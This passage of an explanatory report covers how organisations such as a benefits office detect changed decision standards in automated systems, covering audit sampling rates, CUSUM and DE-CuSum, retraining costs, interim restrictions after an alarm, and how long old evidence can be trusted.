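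expected mistakes ≥ about T/4

That is 250 mistakes in 1,000 tasks and 2,500 in 10,000. An agent that updates its notes after its first mistake makes only one mistake per switch, no matter how many tasks follow.

Asking before acting still helps when a request is unclear. If 200 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, and each question splits the possibilities evenly four ways, the agent gets at most 50 of the 200 wrong after one question and 12 or 13 after two. The proof also assumes that the agent never asks when its notes seem clear. An agent would also discover the switch if it asked about randomly chosen tasks, however sure it was. The result is therefore a reason not to ask only when unsure, but it doesn't show whether to ask before or after acting.

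The limit of one mistake per switch holds only if the user notices every mistake, reports it, and says enough for the agent to act correctly from then on. If she reports one mistake in ten, the agent will have made ten on average by the time she reports one. Claimants whom the benefits office wrongly approves may never report the mistake. A single correction may also be hard to generalise. When a caseworker refuses a letter-only claim, the system can't tell whether she objected to the letter or to something else in the file.

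The limit on mistakes also fails when users are inconsistent. Suppose a user wrongly corrects 5% of the agent's right actions and overlooks 5% of its wrong ones. An agent that rewrites its notes after every correction will be wrong on 5% of tasks in the long run, even if the user's preferences never change, so its mistakes again grow in proportion to time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent does not explicitly handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback.

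The researchers tested four agents on 40 simulated users with household tasks and 20 with shopping tasks. The agents learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again on the same tasks, and gave them a second test. Each cell shows the share of test tasks that an agent got right.

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
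|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps no notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Only asks in advance | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Only learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked in advance ended up doing worse than the agent with no notes. Its notes were now wrong but still seemed clear, so it rarely asked for help.

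The shopping results fit this explanation less well, because the same kind of agent improved from 34.4% to 56.0%. A product had to meet several preferences at once, and the agent could ask only one question per task, so its notes may still have lacked preferences it could ask about. All three agents with notes improved between the shopping tests, so the differences between agents are a better guide to the effect of the change than the scores themselves. In both settings, the change roughly doubled the lead of the agent that did both over the agent that only asked, from 7 points to 14 in shopping and from 16 to 33 in the household tasks.

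Language models played the users and corrected the agent when it made a mistake, while a rule-based program judged the purchases. The results show how much corrections can help under good conditions, but not how often real people would provide them. An organisation that can't count on complaints has to produce its own corrections by checking decisions at random, as the benefits office does with its audit sample.

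### How many decisions to check

The office has been checking 2% of its decisions. Whether that is sensible depends on what labels and mistakes cost. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result, and leaves out the cost of false alarms.

Let q be the share of decisions that caseworkers check and c the cost of one label. At each decision there is a small probability λ that the standard changes. A change raises the share of wrong decisions by Δ, and each wrong decision costs L. A CUSUM chart with threshold h, which gains K units of information per label, needs about h/K labels to detect the change. Because the office checks only a share q of decisions, the system makes h/(qK) decisions before the alarm. The average cost per decision is therefore

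cost = cq + λLΔh/(qK)

Checking more decisions raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means c = λLΔh/(q²K), and therefore

q* = √(λLΔh / (cK))

Suppose the standard changes once per million decisions, or about once every four years at 5,000 decisions a week. A wrong decision costs as much as five labels, the change raises the share of wrong decisions by 10 percentage points, and detection takes 207 labels, as in the earlier example. The best rate is then q* = √(0.000001 × 5 × 0.1 × 207), or about 1%. The office would pay for about 10,000 labels per million decisions. It would detect the change after about 20,000 decisions, of which about 2,000 would be wrong because of the change. Those mistakes would cost as much as another 10,000 labels, and the two costs are always equal at the best rate.

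| What differs from the example | Share to check | Decisions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 20,400 |
| A change every 100,000 decisions | 3.2% | 6,400 |
| A change every 10 million decisions | 0.3% | 64,300 |
| A wrong decision costs as much as 100 labels | 4.5% | 4,500 |
| Disagreement rises from 10% to only 12% | 2.1% | 209,000 |
| Disagreement rises from 10% to 30% | 0.8% | 7,700 |

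Small changes need more checking than large ones because detecting them takes many more labels. Even with twice as much checking, a rise to 12% would go unnoticed for about ten months.

The office doesn't need to find the exact best rate. If it checks twice as many decisions as it should, or half as many, its total cost is only about a quarter higher than the minimum. Its existing rate of 2% is therefore reasonable. A tenfold error in either direction would make the total cost five times the minimum.

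The hardest input to estimate is how often the standard changes. If an office has recorded two changes in a million decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.24 to 7.2 per million. The checking rate depends on the square root of that rate, so this thirtyfold range narrows to checking rates between 0.5% and 2.7%. But the office can count only the changes it noticed. If it has never checked its decisions, a record with no changes is very weak evidence that the standard has been stable.

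Small offices have to check a larger share of their decisions. Suppose an office makes 50 decisions a week, and its standard also changes about once every four years. That is one change per 10,000 decisions, so the best rate is about 10%. The office would collect five labels a week and take about nine months to detect the change, while the larger office would collect about 50 a week and take four weeks. Small offices with the same rules could shorten the delay by pooling their labels, if their standards change together.

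Waiting for caseworkers' judgements doesn't change the best checking rate in this calculation, because a three-week wait adds the same 15,000 decisions whether the office checks 1% of claims or 5%.

### Checking less while the evidence is reassuring

The formula assumes that the office always checks the same share of decisions. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) describes a version of CUSUM, called DE-CuSum, that saves labels by varying that share.

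An ordinary CUSUM chart resets its total to zero whenever the total would become negative. DE-CuSum keeps the negative total, which sets the length of a pause in checking. While the total is below zero, nobody judges the claims in the audit sample, and the program adds a small fixed amount, μ, for each claim it skips. Checking resumes when the total reaches zero.

In the earlier example, a disagreement scores +0.693 and an agreement scores −0.118. Let μ be 0.02. If the caseworker agrees with the system on the first audit claim, the total falls to −0.118 and the office skips the next six claims. If she disagrees, the total rises to 0.693, and caseworkers judge every audit claim until it falls below zero, which takes at least six agreements. Before any change, the long-run share of audit claims that caseworkers judge is about

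share judged = μ / (μ + D)

where D is the average amount by which the total falls per label while the standard is unchanged. Here D is 0.037, so caseworkers judge about 35% of the audit claims.

This saving delays detection only a little when the standard does change. With a threshold of 9.21, the pauses add about 50 audit claims to the 207 that an ordinary CUSUM chart takes to detect a rise to 20%. If the office instead skipped claims at random and judged the same 35%, detection would take about 590 claims. DE-CuSum is faster than random skipping because frequent disagreements push the total well above zero, where the pauses stop.

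With the costs assumed above, an office that draws 2% of its decisions as audit claims and applies DE-CuSum to them would judge only 0.7% of all decisions. Its total cost would equal that of about 13,500 labels per million decisions, a third less than with the best constant rate.

Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that DE-CuSum never raises an alarm earlier than an ordinary chart with the same threshold, so it can't cause more false alarms. They also prove that the extra delay in detecting a change stays below a fixed limit however high the threshold is. In their simulations, where the average measurement shifted by three-quarters of a standard deviation, using half of the measurements delayed detection slightly, and using a quarter delayed it by about six measurements.

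The length of a pause depends only on earlier labels, not on how confident the system is about the next claim, so DE-CuSum can still catch wrong decisions that the system is confident about. Like ordinary CUSUM, it is slow to detect a change that is smaller than expected. After a rise to 12%, for example, the office would keep skipping more than half of its audit claims.

Pauses can become long if some labels carry a lot of evidence. When the office scored simple and complex claims separately, an agreement on a complex claim counted −0.560, which would cause a pause of 28 claims. Banerjee and Veeravalli's version can optionally limit how far the total falls, which also limits the length of a pause.

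### When retraining pays for itself

An alarm doesn't show that retraining is worth its cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compare the two directly. They divide time into periods and add up

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every decision in a period wrong. The retraining cost includes staff time, data collection, testing and computing.

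If the benefits office makes 5,000 decisions a week and a wrong one costs as much as five labels, a week of nothing but mistakes would cost 25,000 labels. Suppose retraining costs 20,000 labels, so α is 0.8. If retraining cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%, it saves 2,500 labels a week and recovers its cost after eight weeks. Retraining wouldn't be worthwhile if the office expected another rule change next month, or if caseworkers were lenient only for the four weeks of December. A cheaper correction, such as an offset, might still be.

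Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over T periods:

retrainings ≤ T − √(α/g)

where g is the most that training on one more period's data can change the error rate. Suppose the standard drifts slowly and g is 1 percentage point a week. With α at 0.8, the limit over eight weeks is below zero, so the office shouldn't retrain. Over twelve weeks the limit is three, but even one retraining wouldn't pay. At best, a retraining in week six would lower the error rate by 6 points for seven weeks, which saves 0.42 and costs 0.8. The formula can therefore rule out retraining in some cases, but it can't show that retraining is worthwhile in the others.

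The researchers built a program that recommends when to retrain by forecasting how accurate the current model and possible future ones will be. It learns from records of how earlier models' accuracy changed as they aged. Because these records are short, the program also estimates how uncertain its forecasts are. It recommends retraining only if a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower with retraining than without it.

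They compared the program with several others, including ADWIN, on seven datasets. The table gives results for electricity prices in New South Wales, which Gama and colleagues had also used. "Perfect foresight" is the best schedule possible with full knowledge of the future.

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
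| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Forecasting program | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained once on average whether retraining was expensive or cheap, because it can't take the cost into account. When retraining was expensive, the best schedule was never to retrain, even though the model was right only 66% of the time. When it was cheap, both ADWIN and the forecasting program retrained too rarely.

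The forecasting program had the lowest cost of the tested methods on six of the seven datasets, though sometimes by a tiny margin. It needs data from earlier periods, and the main experiments gave it about seven. An office facing its first change of standard has no such history. The program also received labels for each period, while the benefits office gets them for only a small share of its decisions.

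Other retraining signals leave out costs. Tziouvaras and colleagues call the score that triggers retraining "expected utility", but an operator would have to account for the costs of retraining and of errors when setting the threshold.

Even a complete calculation lets the office tolerate mistakes when the savings are large enough. This is easier to accept for a badly drafted letter than for a wrongly refused benefit claim, because the person refused does not share in the savings.

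### Between the alarm and the repair

Once the office decides to retrain, it may need several weeks to collect labels, fit the model and test it. Meanwhile, it has to choose which decisions the system may still make alone.

Suppose 600 of the 5,000 claims each week have only an employer's letter. The system approves all of them, and caseworkers would now refuse 570. The table compares four responses, assuming a caseworker's decision costs as much as one label and a wrong decision costs as much as five labels. It counts only the mistakes the new rule causes.

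| Until the repair | Claims for caseworkers each week | Extra wrong decisions each week | Weekly cost, in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system continues as before | 0 | 570 | 2,850 |
| Caseworkers decide letter-only claims | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| The office holds letter-only claims | 0 | 0 | 600 later, plus the cost of waiting |
| Caseworkers decide every claim | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

If the repair takes six weeks, letting the system continue leads to 3,420 wrong approvals. Letting it continue for a day or two may still be reasonable while the office checks whether the alarm is false, especially if the office can reverse the decisions.

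Narrowing the system's remit is the easiest option here, but the office has to know which claims to take away from it, and the system's confidence scores won't identify them. Dolin and colleagues recommend a fixed order of steps for medical systems. After detecting a change, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance it chose in advance. If so, it identifies the patients affected, collects new labels for them and recalibrates the model. In the benefits office, roughly 20 of the disagreements behind the alarm would be letter-only claims that the system had approved and a caseworker had refused. Anyone who read those files together would probably notice the missing payslips.

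Holding decisions makes sense when a mistake would be hard to undo, but it isn't always obvious which mistakes those are. The office may be unable to recover money from someone it wrongly paid, but a claimant who waits six weeks for a payment she is owed may lose her home. If the office holds all the letter-only claims, 30 people a week whom caseworkers would have approved must wait. It could reduce the harm by making provisional payments to people in urgent need and reviewing their claims first.

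A personal assistant can make a similar distinction. If a user's recent edits suggest her preferences have changed, the assistant can keep drafting letters, because she can still edit them, but it should ask before sending one. It should save such requests for the few actions that matter, since the testers who saw many permission prompts approved nearly all of the dangerous actions.

Few offices that have automated their decisions still have enough caseworkers to handle every claim, even if handing them all over seems the safest response. If 5,000 claims arrive each week and caseworkers can handle 1,000, the backlog reaches 24,000 after six weeks. Tired caseworkers working through such a backlog would also produce poor training labels.

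If the system decides fewer claims alone, caseworkers' judgements on the rest provide useful labels. With 600 letter-only claims a week, caseworkers judge about 120 a day, four times the 30 that would be enough to correct the system separately for this group. Within a day or two, the office could therefore confirm the new rule, write it into a program and send caseworkers only the exceptions.

The office also needs a test for ending the restrictions. Dolin and colleagues' test treats performance as acceptable unless there is evidence that it isn't, so with only a few labels, the system will usually pass even when the repair has failed. Before restoring the system's full remit, the office should instead require evidence that the error rate is back within the tolerance. If the repaired system disagrees with caseworkers on 10% of claims, the office needs about 600 labels to be reasonably sure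 that the true rate is below 12%. A 2% audit sample would take six weeks to supply them, so the office should check more claims for a while after a repair.

### How long old evidence lasts

Sometimes no fresh labels arrive at all, for example because outcomes take months to become known. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this a "blind period" and proposes a score for the evidence that an organisation still has. The score combines four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

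- completeness, the share of recent decisions with confirmed labels
- freshness, which falls exponentially as the latest labels get older
- reliability, or how accurately the evidence describes current outcomes
- representativeness, or how well it covers the current mix of cases

The score is a weighted average of completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness. It is multiplied by a penalty if completeness or reliability is below a set minimum, so fresh evidence can't fully make up for missing evidence. A score of at least 0.8 counts as sufficient, and a score below 0.5 as too low. Suppose completeness is 0.5, freshness 0.6, and reliability and representativeness 0.9 each. With the weights Solozobov used for card fraud (20%, 30%, 30% and 20%), the average is 0.73. If the required completeness is 0.6, the penalty is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and the score drops to 0.61.

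Solozobov tested the score on about 590,000 card transactions with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. After 60 days, the score was 0.418 if nothing had changed and 0.242 if the relationship between transactions and fraud had changed. Both are below the minimum of 0.5, so the evidence would count as too old after two months even without a change. How fast the evidence ages depends on the decay rate and weights the organisation chooses.

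A bank in a real blind period couldn't tell these two situations apart, because most of the difference comes from reliability, which nobody can measure without labels. In the same experiment, monitors that used no labels couldn't detect the changed relationship either. The score is therefore more useful for deciding when old evidence is too old to rely on than for measuring how well the system works now.

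The benefits office can set such a date from its estimate of how often the standard changes. If it changes once per million decisions on average, the chance that it is still the same after n decisions is

P(no change) = e^(−n/1,000,000)

After three weeks and 15,000 decisions, the chance that the standard has not changed is 98.5%. After a year it is 77%. An office that wants to be 95% sure that the standard is unchanged could let the system decide roughly 51,000 claims, or ten weeks' worth, without new human judgements. It would then have to obtain new judgements or restrict what the system may decide. If the standard might be changing ten times as often, the limit falls to one week.

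Solozobov lists closer review, a fallback procedure and escalation to senior staff as possible responses to a low score, but leaves the choice to each organisation. Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act is similarly open, requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release in proportion to the technology and its risks. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 have postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

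As Solozobov points out, rules of this kind require continuous monitoring but don't specify how good the evidence must be. A provider could track a system's inputs every day and still miss a changed standard. The duty also falls on the provider, which may be a software company that never sees the caseworkers' new judgements. In that case, the benefits office would have to share its audit results with the company, preferably under a contract that also sets out who may restrict the system after an alarm.
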